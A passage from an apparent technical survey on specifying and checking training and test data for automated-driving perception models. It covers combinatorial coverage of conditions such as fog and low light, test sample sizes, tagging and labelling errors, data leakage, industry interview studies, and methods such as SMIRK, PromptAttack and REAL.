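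Three images can cover every pair of difficulties among fog, low light and a partly hidden sign without showing all three together. One shows a fully visible sign in fog and low light, another a partly hidden sign in fog by day, and the last a partly hidden sign in clear air and low light. Hawkins added the combination of all three to his verification data after talking to domain experts, so he evidently considered it a real risk.

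Any set of 16 images can contain at most 320 of the 847 triples, or 38%. Requiring every triple takes more work, but engineers can limit the extra work to the conditions that worry them most. Fog, ambient light and the hidden part of the sign form only 36 triples. The stop-sign team could require all 36, and only pairs for everything else.

*TestifAI* (2026) tries to predict the outcomes of larger combinations of disturbances from tests of pairs. On five vision and language benchmarks, its aggregate error was below 7% for combinations of three and four. This could help engineers decide which triples to collect first. But the error on a single combination can still be large, and the method needs a trained model to test.

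Another extension, *CIT4DNN* (2024), covers variation that nobody has listed. It uses a generative model that produces images from a short string of numbers, and applies combinatorial testing to those numbers instead of to named conditions. This can produce rare and varied test images. The drawback for planning data collection is that the numbers usually have no names, so an engineer can't send a driver out to find a particular value the way they could for fog.

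### How many examples a test needs

Covering a pair once says little about how a detector performs on it. Suppose the requirement is that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in a given condition. If its true rate were exactly 95%, it would find 59 independent signs in a row with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A run of 59 signs without a miss therefore shows at least 95% detection with 95% confidence. The general formula, for a required rate *p* and confidence *C*, is:

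*n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)*

If the test allows one miss, the number of signs needed rises to 93. Developers have to choose between these tests beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding signs until the result looks good.

Even a detector that finds 99% of signs has only a 55% chance of passing the shorter test, which requires finding all 59. Developers who expect an occasional miss should plan a larger test from the start.

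Testing each of the 1,728 combinations this way would take 101,952 signs. Testing each pair takes at least 944, because rain and fog form 16 pairs and each needs 59 signs. But testing pairs supports a weaker claim. If only two of the 59 signs in heavy rain and darkness are half hidden, the result provides almost no evidence about half-hidden signs on rainy nights.

Running many tests at once also makes it more likely that some pairs will pass by chance. If a detector fell just short of 95% in all 183 pairs, about nine would probably still pass. Engineers can demand higher confidence for each pair, which takes more signs, or state that the 95% applies to each pair separately.

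### Why training has no equivalent number

The formula for testing works because it treats the detector as fixed, with its success rate as the only unknown. Training changes the detector, and how much it learns from another 100 rainy images depends on the network, its earlier training, how varied the images are and how much it can transfer from dry ones.

In Rolf and colleagues' curve, error falls as the number of examples rises, at a rate set by an exponent. The number of images needed can vary widely with that exponent. Suppose a shortage of examples accounts for eight percentage points of error at 1,000 images, and developers want to reduce this to two points. They would need about 19,000 images with the exponent of 0.47 that the researchers measured for animal photographs, but about 43 million with the 0.13 measured for younger patients' skin images. Developers would have to run experiments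 with trained models to find the exponent for stop signs in heavy rain.

A minimum in a training-data requirement is therefore an estimate. Engineers can base it on earlier projects or on a pilot model trained with increasing amounts of data, and revise it after testing. They can't reuse the figure of 59 test signs, because training a detector might take far more images than showing that it works.

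### Comparing a dataset with a description of the domain

Every count so far depends on the list of conditions being right. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, instead build a reference from knowledge about the domain and compare the dataset with it, looking for aspects of a concept that are missing or under-represented.

Barzamini and Rahimi applied the method to three widely used driving datasets and found weaknesses common to all three, including variants of concepts that appeared too rarely. In a qualitative evaluation, about 75% of the topics the method generated were relevant. An engineer would have to discard about 50 topics from a list of 200, which is manageable. The relevance score doesn't measure how many important topics the method missed, which is a more serious error for safety.

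A related study of domain specifications by Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) also filled such gaps. The researchers automatically gathered existing knowledge about the concept "pedestrian" and used it to decide what to add to pedestrian datasets. Models trained on the extended datasets met the accuracy requirements better than models produced by what the study calls brute-force machine learning. Like the wheelchair experiment by Barzamini and Shahzad, this result supports choosing additions by meaning instead of just collecting more data. Neither result establishes that adding the missing concepts to the training data will make a model meet a safety target.

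Other references focus on what makes images difficult. The CV-HAZOP checklist, from a paper on *test data for dependable computer vision applications*, contains more than 1,000 visual hazards that engineers can use to compare datasets and find gaps. One entry combines the guideword "more" with the parameter "light source intensity" to describe overexposed objects. *DRGM* (2025) covers data requirements more broadly and models them as goals, so that engineers can judge which of several datasets serves a system better, though even the best of them may have gaps.

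### A process tested on stop signs and railway track

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine coverage with tests of a trained model. In their process, engineers first choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it can reveal. They calculate the measure and add data if the result is below the target. They then test the model on the new data, and if the model does worse than before, they treat the additions as useful test cases. They can repeat the process with another measure.

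The model missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original GTSRB images. Because the conditions covered did not include snow, artificial snow was added to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

The railway study used RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. Sahu and Carlan trained a model on 4,200 of them to mark the pixels that show track and other objects, and tested it on 1,000. The model's mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and labelled areas averaged over the classes, was 57.68%.

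The dataset covered 712 of the 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but this figure didn't account for fog because the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added artificial fog to all the test images, mean IoU fell to 43.87%.

The stop-sign conditions show how much omitting a condition from the list can inflate a dataset's measured coverage. Suppose a collection has no foggy images but contains every pair of the other values. With fog on the list, it covers 132 of 183 pairs, or 72%. If engineers forget fog altogether, the list shrinks to 115 pairs, and the same images cover 100% of them.

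The railway model's score could have dropped for reasons other than missing training data, because fog hides detail from any model and artificial fog may differ from real fog. A better test would be to train a second model on data that includes fog and compare the two models on real foggy track.

The rule for keeping new test data has a similar weakness, because it selects for difficulty whether or not the images are realistic. Sahu and Carlan altered stop-sign images to produce patterns of network activity that the test set had not produced. The model missed 98.33% of the signs in the altered images. Under the rule, these images would be excellent test cases, but a car might never see anything like them, so someone has to check that each addition belongs in the operating domain.

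Sahu and Carlan also point out that their measure counts a pair as covered once it has one image, and they suggest checking afterwards how many images each scenario has. Minimum counts like those Cheng and colleagues proposed would build this check into the coverage figure.

### Tags that are wrong or too coarse

Some tags are easy to produce. A car's clock and position give the time of day and the type of road, and its wipers give a rough indication of rain. Other properties, such as damage to a sign, can be tagged only by a person or a program that examines the image. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can answer questions about a picture, could do much of this tagging. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a modern data pipeline that uses these models to select images.

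*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a workflow in which large pretrained models tag images and a combinatorial search then looks for groups of images on which a perception model performs poorly. Because the automatic tags can be wrong, the workflow has a separate step to deal with tagging errors. The evaluation included the driving and railway datasets Cityscapes, BDD100K and RailSem19.

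Even a low tagging error rate can hide a gap in a rare condition. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images contains 1,000 images of rainy nights, and the requirement is 1,500. A tagging model recognises 90% of the rainy-night images and wrongly tags 2% of the others. It tags 900 images correctly and 1,980 wrongly, for a total of 2,880. The dataset passes, although fewer than a third of the tagged images show a rainy night.

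Engineers can correct the count if they know the tagging model's error rates. With *t* as the share of images that carry the tag, *s* as the share of real cases that the model recognises and *f* as the share of other images that it tags wrongly, the true share is:

*(t − f) / (s − f)*

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1,000 images. However, a small error in the estimated rate of false tags can change the result substantially. If engineers believed the rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, they would calculate about 1,560 images and the dataset would pass again. For rare conditions, having people check every tagged image is safer, and checking 2,880 images takes far less work than checking 100,000.

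Error rates also differ between conditions, so a single accuracy figure for all tags isn't enough. For example, a model that reliably distinguishes day from night may be poor at judging whether a sign is 10% or 50% hidden.

Correct tags can still be too coarse. A lit shopping street and an unlit country road both count as "night", so 1,500 night images could come entirely from city centres. Splitting "dark" into lit and unlit roads would add 576 full combinations to the stop-sign list but only 18 pairs. Counting pairs therefore makes finer categories practical, which may be more useful than counting larger combinations of coarse ones.

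Gladisch and colleagues' analysis of two public datasets shows how the choice of categories affects measured coverage. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, lacked the detailed metadata they needed, so they used 34 object labels and recorded whether each was present in an image. An object counted as present if it filled at least 50 pixels, so a distant figure five pixels wide and ten tall could count. For any two labels, there are four combinations of present and absent, or 2,244 across all the labels. The training images covered 89.8% of these combinations and the validation images 82.9%. A2D2, a larger driving dataset, covered 96.4% of 2,812 combinations.

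Most of the shortfall in the Cityscapes training data has little to do with safety. Three labels had the same value in every image. Part of the recording car was always visible, an area outside the region of interest was always present, and the number-plate label never appeared. These labels account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and excluding them from the list would raise coverage to about 98%. To cover 100% of the original list, a team would have to collect images in which the recording car was out of view.

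The higher figure doesn't measure coverage of weather or lighting either, because the labels describe objects. Engineers need to see the list of missing combinations along with the percentage. For example, the list for the validation data showed that it had no tunnels, which could matter a great deal.

### Counting the same scene twice

Video makes datasets look larger than they are. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark has about 250,000 annotated frames with 350,000 bounding boxes, but only 2,300 different pedestrians, according to *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015). That averages about 152 boxes per pedestrian. At 30 frames a second, one pedestrian could supply all 59 examples for a test in about two seconds.

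To estimate roughly how many independent examples such groups amount to, statisticians divide the total number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames in each group and *r* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, 1,500 night frames from 50 drives, with 30 frames per drive and a similarity of 0.8, are equivalent to about 62 independent frames.

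When near-identical frames end up in both training and test data, they inflate the test scores, a problem called data leakage. Keeping all frames from a drive in the same set isn't always enough to prevent it, because two drives along the same street on different days show the same buildings, signs and parked cars.

*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) reports that the RailSem19 images come from 530 video sequences, which is about 16 images per sequence. If developers chose 4,200 training images and 1,000 test images at random, almost every test image would have others from its own sequence in the training set. The images vary widely, so this overlap should be less of a problem than it is with neighbouring frames, but splitting by sequence would still give a more trustworthy score.

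Software can search for duplicates with perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code so that near-identical images have similar codes. Hashing is fast but can miss the same scene from another angle. A neural network can instead turn each image into a list of numbers that changes less with the viewpoint. This finds more matches but needs more computing power and a carefully chosen threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too loose, the software will treat two different foggy roads as duplicates and delete one of the few foggy scenes in the collection.

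Engineers don't seem to use these tools routinely. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten perception engineers at a car manufacturer. All of them could describe leakage, but machine-learning engineers associated it with splitting data, while design and verification engineers associated it with representative data and coverage of scenarios. They usually discovered leakage because a result looked odd, not because a tool had found it. Ten people at one company can't represent the industry, but leakage raises scores, which makes it hard to detect by looking for poor results.

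Babu and colleagues describe route-aware splitting as one remedy, in which all drives along a route go into the same set. This requires reliable location metadata and can create a new gap. If every tunnel in a collection lies on one route, tunnels can appear in the training data or the test data, but not both. Engineers therefore have to recount coverage for each set after the split and, in this case, record a drive through a tunnel on another route.

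## Whether engineers write and use data requirements in practice

The methods described so far assume that a team has written data requirements and compares its data with them. In interviews, some perception engineers say they write down how much data to collect and in what mix, but struggle to define variety or to link their numbers to a safety goal.

### Ten interviews on choosing training data

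Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems. Eight came from five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. The other two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups. Eight challenges, in three of the groups, concern training data. The other nine concern only runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use.

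Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines or processes for selecting data. Teams could be following habits they had developed over the years and never properly documented. Six interviewees said that requirements on variety and criteria for completeness were missing. One team had agreed to collect data under varying weather conditions, and its engineer asked, "What does that mean?" Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. These engineers already knew that weather and lighting matter, but they had no specified amount of data for each condition.

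Three interviewees said that uncertainty about where the system would operate made it hard to specify the data. A related challenge is that the operating domain itself depends on the available data, which can make the search for gaps circular. If a team leaves fog out of the domain because it has no images of fog, comparing the data with the domain will show no gap, even if the car will drive in fog. To avoid this, engineers can write down the intended domain before they look at the data and record every later restriction.

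Five interviewees said the standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. One pointed out that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only a process for software. A requirements engineer added that the standard doesn't cover whether data are representative. These complaints predate ISO/PAS 8800, which covers datasets, but developers must still work out what completeness means for their own data.

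Six of the ten interviewees mentioned variety, but the sample is too small to give a precise estimate for the industry. Even if it were random, the industry share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. It also wasn't random, because contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview.

A journal version, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), uses the same ten interviews and adds that the interviewees had three to 25 years of experience. It includes a survey of whether six requirements experts agreed with the recommendations, which does not test the recommendations themselves. A written data requirement can be useful after training. In the article's example, if training images must have a minimum brightness, a monitor in the car can raise an alarm when the camera's images fall below it.

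### What carmakers and suppliers write down

Two other papers from 2023 draw on the same seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The 19 participants worked for three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, which labels images for other firms. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers what the participants said about data, labels and business relationships, while *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers what they said about requirements. Because both papers report the same interviews, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

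Some participants do write data requirements. One described Word documents that set out the quantity and distribution of the data to collect. Habibullah and colleagues also report a practice similar to the coverage checks in the previous section. Engineers sort camera images by the conditions in the operating domain, see what is missing and collect more images.

Often, though, teams work out the data requirement only after they have trained a model. One engineer described a loop in which the team records and labels data, trains models, checks the accuracy for each class and then asks the data selection team for more examples of certain classes. Heyn and colleagues recommend accepting that engineers can only write a data specification through such iterations. But a team can't use accuracy figures to find a condition that is missing from both the training data and the test data.

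Participants in all seven interviews discussed breaking a safety goal down into requirements. One started from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and divided it among the parts of the system. Participants could often work out how accurate a component had to be, but found it much harder to work out what that meant for the data and labels. One explained that developers have to translate system requirements into data requirements, and that things easily get lost in so many translations. This happened in the stop-sign example, where the data requirements left out the 80-metre detection distance.

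Purchasing makes this harder. A carmaker can traditionally send a blueprint to five suppliers and choose the cheapest. A participant said this was impossible with machine learning, because both sides need to revise the specification as they go without renegotiating the contract each time. Suppliers receive abstract demands, such as never missing a pedestrian. Carmakers also press them for better quality metrics, which the suppliers find hard to define too. Two participants had received clear, precise requirements that still turned out to be unachievable, in one case because of the data the client had supplied.

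If a contract specifies only the number of images, the supplier also has no reason to collect them on rainy nights, which the emergency brake's dataset lacked.

After the interviews, the researchers held a workshop where 25 people from industry, including five of the interviewees, voted on which topics mattered most. Variety came first among the aspects of data quality, with about five of the 46 votes on data (11%), compared with two for correctness. Consistency came first among the labelling topics, with about five of 31 votes, but three other topics had four each. These rankings could easily change with a different group of people.

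### How a label definition can hide a gap

The interviews give a better reason than the votes to worry about consistency. One participant said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently, so the same type of object was given one class in one image and another in the next. The participant thought this mattered more than errors of a few pixels in a bounding box.

Such differences can make a shortage disappear from the count. Suppose a set of rainy night images shows 400 people on foot and 200 on e-scooters, and the requirements are at least 500 pedestrians and 300 e-scooter riders. The same images give three different results:

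| How annotators label e-scooter riders | Pedestrians counted (500 needed) | E-scooter riders counted (300 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| As e-scooter riders | 400 | 200 |
| As pedestrians | 600 | 0 |
| Half each way, because there is no rule | 500 | 100 |

Only the first row shows the true shortages of 100 pedestrians and 100 e-scooter riders. In the other two rows, the pedestrian requirement appears to be met, so a project with no separate requirement for e-scooters would find no gap.

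Testing may not reveal the problem. If the test images also have e-scooter riders labelled as pedestrians, a model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct. The car could then brake too late for riders, as described earlier.

A dataset can appear to cover people who are missing from its labels. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, report uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators who decide that a worker doesn't count may draw no box if no other class fits. Detector training usually treats everything outside the boxes as background, so each of these images would train the model to ignore a construction worker. A metadata search for construction sites would still find the images, so the sites would appear to be covered.

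### What had changed by 2025

Saeeda and colleagues conducted 19 interviews between September 2024 and February 2025, with 20 participants from six companies and four research organisations. They studied annotation requirements, the instructions that determine what annotators label and how. The companies they describe are more organised than those in the earlier interviews. These companies write the instructions together with annotators and other specialists, track versions and revise the instructions after feedback.

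The old complaints persist, however. In 16 of the 19 interviews, participants mentioned gaps in how annotation requirements cover edge cases (rare or ambiguous scenes). One participant still called defining annotation requirements mostly ad hoc, and another couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Lengthening the instructions isn't an easy solution, because they often exceed 140 pages already, according to Saeeda and colleagues.

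Companies have also begun to measure whether annotators agree. In the 2022 interviews, Heyn and colleagues had seen no sign that they used the available methods. The 2025 study mentions Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A high overall agreement score can hide complete disagreement about a rare type of road user. Suppose two annotators label the same 900 people on foot, 60 cyclists and 40 e-scooter riders as either pedestrians or riders. One labels all the e-scooter riders as pedestrians, the other labels them all as riders, and they agree about everyone else. Their observed agreement is 96%. Chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 85.2%, so kappa is 0.73, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. To find the problem, the team would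 have to calculate agreement separately for e-scooter riders.

Tight budgets and deadlines can create gaps after the data have been collected. Some teams could label only 20% of their recordings, and participants said that annotators skipped edge cases to meet quotas. A team that recorded 1,500 rainy night images might therefore have only 300 to train on, or fewer if annotators skipped the difficult ones. To find such gaps, engineers need to count labelled examples rather than recordings.

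One participant reported a cut in manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. If 20 images in a batch have mislabelled e-scooter riders, a random check of 10% of the images has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. At 5%, the chance falls to 64%.

Saeeda and colleagues list ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality, among the standards common in this work. They don't list ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared during the interviews, so the study can't show whether the newer document has helped.

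### The DARS proposal

Peng and colleagues designed DARS in response to these labelling problems. First, the people who need the data and the people who label it fill in an Annotation Negotiation Card for the dataset. The card records what the system is for, which conditions the data must represent, the legal limits, the classes and tools, the quality checks, and who may change the instructions. Each rule for annotators then follows a template: "When [something appears], in [a given setting], the annotator shall [do something]." Each rule also has a reason, an acceptance test and a link back to the card.

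In one example, a carmaker, a supplier and an annotation company agree on data for emergency braking in cities. The card defines someone riding an e-scooter as a rider and someone pushing one as a pedestrian. It also states that the car uses this distinction to predict speed. Wheelchair users count as riders but get an extra label because they usually move more slowly.

The same card sets minimum shares for road users in the data that annotators receive: 15% e-scooter users, 10% wheelchair users and 5% children. But its rider class combines bicycles, e-scooters and skateboards, and its only extra label is for wheelchairs, so nobody could use the finished labels to check the quotas for e-scooter users or children. Peng and colleagues say a full specification would have more rules, such as rules for age groups. Engineers can avoid this problem by checking that every condition with a quota has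 a label or a metadata field.

The quotas are also percentages with no minimum number of different people, so the same wheelchair user appearing in 20 frames could fill the quota for a batch of 200 labelled road users.

For privacy reasons, the card also requires annotators to flag scenes such as accidents and exclude them from the dataset. It defines a pedestrian as a live person on foot who is, for example, walking, running or standing. Together, these rules could remove most examples of people lying in the road, whom an emergency braking system needs to recognise.

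Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS against 18 types of labelling error from earlier research by members of the same group. Of the 44 root causes behind these errors, they judged that the card addresses 29 and the rule template 18, with some overlap. They counted a cause as addressed if DARS has a place for the team to deal with it. The comparison does not show whether teams would fill in that place well, and DARS has not yet had a trial in industry.

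### Requirements that go out of date

A team that writes a good data requirement can still miss a gap later because the car has changed. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) call the build-up of outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements "requirements debt". Putting off the fixes tends to make them more work. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. The text refers to 13 companies, but the table of interviewees names 11.

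According to Saeeda and Abraham, the debt grows when teams change models, sensors or functions faster than they update the documents and tests. For example, the emergency brake needs about 26 metres to stop the car from 50 km/h, so its data requirement might specify pedestrians up to 30 metres away. If designers raise the brake's top operating speed to 60 km/h, it needs about 36 metres. The old dataset still meets the requirement, but it may contain no pedestrians at 36 metres, where the car now has to start braking.

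One interviewee said the main requirement for a new model is that any loss of performance be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. A team can apply this rule safely only if it has recorded which conditions must not get worse, because a large loss on rainy nights, for example, can go unnoticed in an overall score.

Saeeda and Abraham suggest keeping a register of checks that the team has postponed. For data requirements, this could mean that whenever a camera or the operating domain changes, the team marks every linked requirement as unchecked until someone has reviewed it and recounted the data. This depends on traceability links, which engineers say are hard to maintain.

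The study contains little direct evidence about gaps in training data. Many of its quotations describe new technology, and the researchers themselves connect these to debt. For instance, they cite a remark about a future move to quantum computing to support a point about postponed verification. The interviews make it plausible that data requirements go out of date, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it has led to unsafe models.

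### How to find out whether written requirements help

These papers draw on four sets of interviews with at most 65 people. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg led all four, and most of the participants worked in Europe, many of them in Sweden. Some people may have taken part in more than one set. Similar answers across the sets are therefore good evidence that these engineers find data hard to specify, but weaker evidence about companies in China or the United States.

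Interviewees can report only the gaps they know about. An engineer who never noticed that a dataset has no wheelchair users would report no problem. The researchers also asked mainly about challenges, so teams whose methods work well had less opportunity to say so. To estimate how often companies miss gaps, someone would have to check a sample of real datasets against the conditions in which the cars are supposed to work.

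Testing whether written requirements prevent gaps would require a comparison. Researchers could remove ten known conditions from a dataset, give copies to 20 teams and ask half to write data requirements before looking at the images. If those teams found eight of the ten gaps on average and the others found five, the difference would give a first estimate of the benefit. The researchers would need to record the hours each team spent, because extra time alone could explain the result. Peng and colleagues plan to measure the effect of DARS in working annotation pipelines, and could make a similar comparison by including teams that don't use DARS.

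## Whether gaps can be found before a model is trained

Engineers can look for data gaps before training, by comparing the data with written requirements, or afterwards, by testing the model and tracing its failures back to the data. Looking before training makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. Engineers can state in advance which conditions the data must contain.
2. They can describe the available data in the same terms.
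3. If the data miss a requirement, the trained model is likely to be unsafe in that condition.
4. Finding the gap early leaves cheaper or better remedies than finding it late.

If engineers can't name the conditions or count them in the data, they can't compare the data with the requirements. If unmet requirements don't predict failures, the team will spend money on harmless gaps and overlook dangerous ones. If the same remedies are available at every stage, the team might as well wait for the test results.

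### What SMIRK's developers could write down in advance

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the data requirements and the complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes if the remaining evidence is strong enough.

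The team deliberately kept the operating domain small, limiting it to single-lane country roads on clear days, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They wrote 20 data requirements, adapting most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues' work on pedestrian crossings but replacing the word "sufficient" with more specific terms. For example, the data must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at all speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. This range extends beyond the distance at which SMIRK first looks for a stationary pedestrian, which is four seconds of travel, or 78 metres at 70 km/h.

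The team then programmed the simulator to produce the data. They ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and positions, for a total of 4,928.

Comparing the requirements with this plan reveals a gap before the simulator generates any images. The pedestrians in the scenarios move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second. The fastest speed, 14.4 km/h, is close to the required 15 km/h, but the scenarios include no stationary pedestrians, which both the requirement and the operating domain cover. This is an easy case of early detection because both lists are short and give speeds.

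Whether there is another gap depends on which part of the data the requirement covers. The data must include every type of pedestrian in the domain, and the whole collection does. But the team put each figure into only one of three sets, so the development data, which they used for training, contain two men and one woman. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. The team separated the figures because the images vary so little that testing a model on a figure from its training data would be an easy test. They had only one child figure, so they could not use it for both training and testing.

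The list of pedestrian types also came from the simulator's catalogue. All its children are boys and all its road workers are men, so the domain contains no girls or women road workers, and a comparison can't show that they are missing. That is reasonable for a simulated world where nobody else exists, but defining the domain this way for a real road would hide gaps in the training data.

One of three lessons that Borg and colleagues single out from the project is that training on simulated images particularly limits the value of negative examples, which show the model what is not a pedestrian. Just under 2% of SMIRK's development images have no pedestrian. Nearly all of these are empty scenes and the rest contain a cylinder, whereas a real road has dogs, bins and signposts. The published table that links data requirements to safety requirements has no column for the requirement on negative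 examples, so a reviewer working from the table would have missed that requirement.

The other two lessons are about people, and no data requirement would have settled either matter. The team needed internal training because measuring how well an object detector works is unintuitive. Everyone also had to agree on the trade-offs in the formula before the team could use it to choose the best model.

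### Training data that nobody can list

SMIRK's developers knew exactly what was in their images because they had generated them, but most teams start from a model that someone else has trained. Hawkins built the stop-sign detector by further training a network from a self-driving truck's perception system, which saves time and computing power. His five data requirements applied only to the new images. If the truck's data had included thousands of foggy signs, the detector might detect signs in fog better than a count of the new images suggests. If the truck's developers had labelled some objects differently, their labels could also have introduced errors into the detector.

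An engineer in this position can still count the new data and give credit for the earlier training only where tests show that it helps. This is the cautious choice for a safety case, but it makes a gap in the new data a weaker sign that the model will fail, because the earlier data may already have filled that gap.

End-to-end driving systems, which learn to turn sensor readings into a path or steering commands, pose a different problem. Abbaspour and colleagues divide them into three families: those that still have separate modules for perception and planning, those that plan a path without any explicit perception task, and those built on vision-language models.

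A system without a perception task draws no boxes around pedestrians, so engineers can't require it to find 99.5% of them. They can require it not to hit anyone, but this gives less guidance on what the data should contain. Its training examples may be recordings of human driving with no pedestrian labels to count. Someone would have to tag the scenes separately, which would introduce the tagging errors described earlier. If the system is based on a vision-language model, even this may be impossible for much of the data, because the model's developer may have trained it on web images that the carmaker has never seen.

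Counting therefore works best for a perception model that a team trains on its own labelled recordings. For the newer designs, engineers can list the conditions the driving recordings must contain, but they have to rely more on testing to find out what the model has already learned.

### The haze limit

Before training, Hawkins checked the stop-sign data and found too few examples of heavy rain. He found the limit in fog only when he tested the finished model, which met the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

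He doesn't convert this setting into a distance that a driver can see. Suppose it means that the haze halves a sign's contrast. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so at distance *d*, in fog with visibility *V*, an object keeps this share of its contrast:

*0.05^(d/V)*

A sign 80 metres away would lose half its contrast in fairly light fog, with visibility of about 346 metres. A sign 20 metres away would lose that much only if visibility fell to about 86 metres. The model might therefore recognise nearby signs in dense fog but miss distant ones in light fog, and the car needs to recognise distant signs to stop in time.

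The figure of 0.5 depends on the network, the training and the camera as well as the data, so counting foggy images could not have produced it. Hawkins trained many candidate models on the same development data and had to test them to find out which ones met the requirements. More foggy images might raise the limit, or distant signs might be too faint. He doesn't report retraining the model to find out which.

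An unmet requirement also does not always lead to a failure. In the X-ray experiments by Alloula and colleagues, adding older patients to the further training data did not measurably change the model's results for older patients. To judge how well an early check predicts failures, an engineer would need to know what share of the unsafe conditions it finds and what share of its warnings are false. Suppose a check flags 20 out of 100 conditions, and the trained model turns out to be unsafe in 12 of the 20 and in 8 of the other 80. The check has then found 60% of the unsafe conditions, and 40% of its warnings were false. Hawkins reports neither figure, so his example shows that a data check can miss a weakness but not how often.

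### Searching a trained model for weak subgroups

The main objection to relying on early checks is that some weaknesses are specific to a particular model and can be found only by testing it. To find such weaknesses, Metzen and colleagues built PromptAttack, which searches for rare subgroups that an image classifier gets wrong.

Experts first choose the conditions that define the operating domain. Software picks combinations of these conditions by n-wise coverage and turns each combination into a short description. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces 16 pictures for each description, and the classifier labels them. The software then ranks the combinations by the median probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so that a few badly drawn pictures don't dominate the result.

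In the main experiment, the researchers tested when five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mistook minivans for other vehicles. The researchers varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Covering every triple of values took 1,230 of these combinations, with 19,680 pictures in total.

One of the worst subgroups was pictures of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures as snowploughs, while a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for 1%. This suggests that an engineer could not have predicted from the data alone whether orange minivans in snow would be a problem, because the answer depended on the model.

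The researchers also tried 16 real photographs that matched the description, and the difference between the models almost disappeared. ConvNeXt-B mistook six for snowploughs and VGG16 mistook eight. Sixteen photographs are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that both had the weakness and that the generated pictures did not reveal it in ConvNeXt-B.

A weakness that several models share may come from the data. Metzen and colleagues suggest that photographs of snowploughs show snowy forests more often than photographs of minivans do, that snowploughs are more often orange, and that a rear view hides the plough. If they are right, someone could have found the weakness before training by counting the photographs that show orange minivans from behind in snow.

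In practice, hardly anyone would have counted that combination. Changing one condition at a time did not mislead another classifier, ViT-B/16, but changing all of them together made it label 300 out of 1,000 minivans as snowploughs. Explaining most of these errors took at least three conditions at once. A dataset could therefore contain orange minivans, minivans in snow and minivans from behind, pass a check of every pair of conditions, and still leave this weakness in place. A trained model helps show which of the thousands of rare combinations matter.

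PromptAttack also has limitations. If the generator draws a snowplough when asked for a minivan, the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error. Some subgroups, such as scenes that share a certain layout, are hard to describe in words. And if the generator can't draw a certain group of people because its own training data lacked them, the search can't test how the classifier treats them, so it misses the same gap in the data it was meant to check.

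Boreiko, Hein and Metzen continued this work with a 2023 paper on object detectors and a 2024 paper that generates controlled scenes. According to Moustafa and colleagues, these methods set requirements for specific visual and geometric features and test a model on rare subgroups that have those features. They all need a trained model, as does Moustafa and colleagues' own method, although the paper's title calls it requirements-driven.

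### REAL's braking experiments

The most detailed account of working backwards from failures is REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), a framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026. They applied it to a simulated car in which a YOLOv5 network detects pedestrians and a conventional controller applies the brakes. The network was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

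The scenarios come from the grammar mentioned earlier, and one might have a child crossing from the left in fog. An evolutionary program creates a population of scenarios and runs them in the CARLA simulator. It favours those in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason, and it builds new scenarios from them. The researchers discard failures in scenarios outside the operating domain, such as extreme fog.

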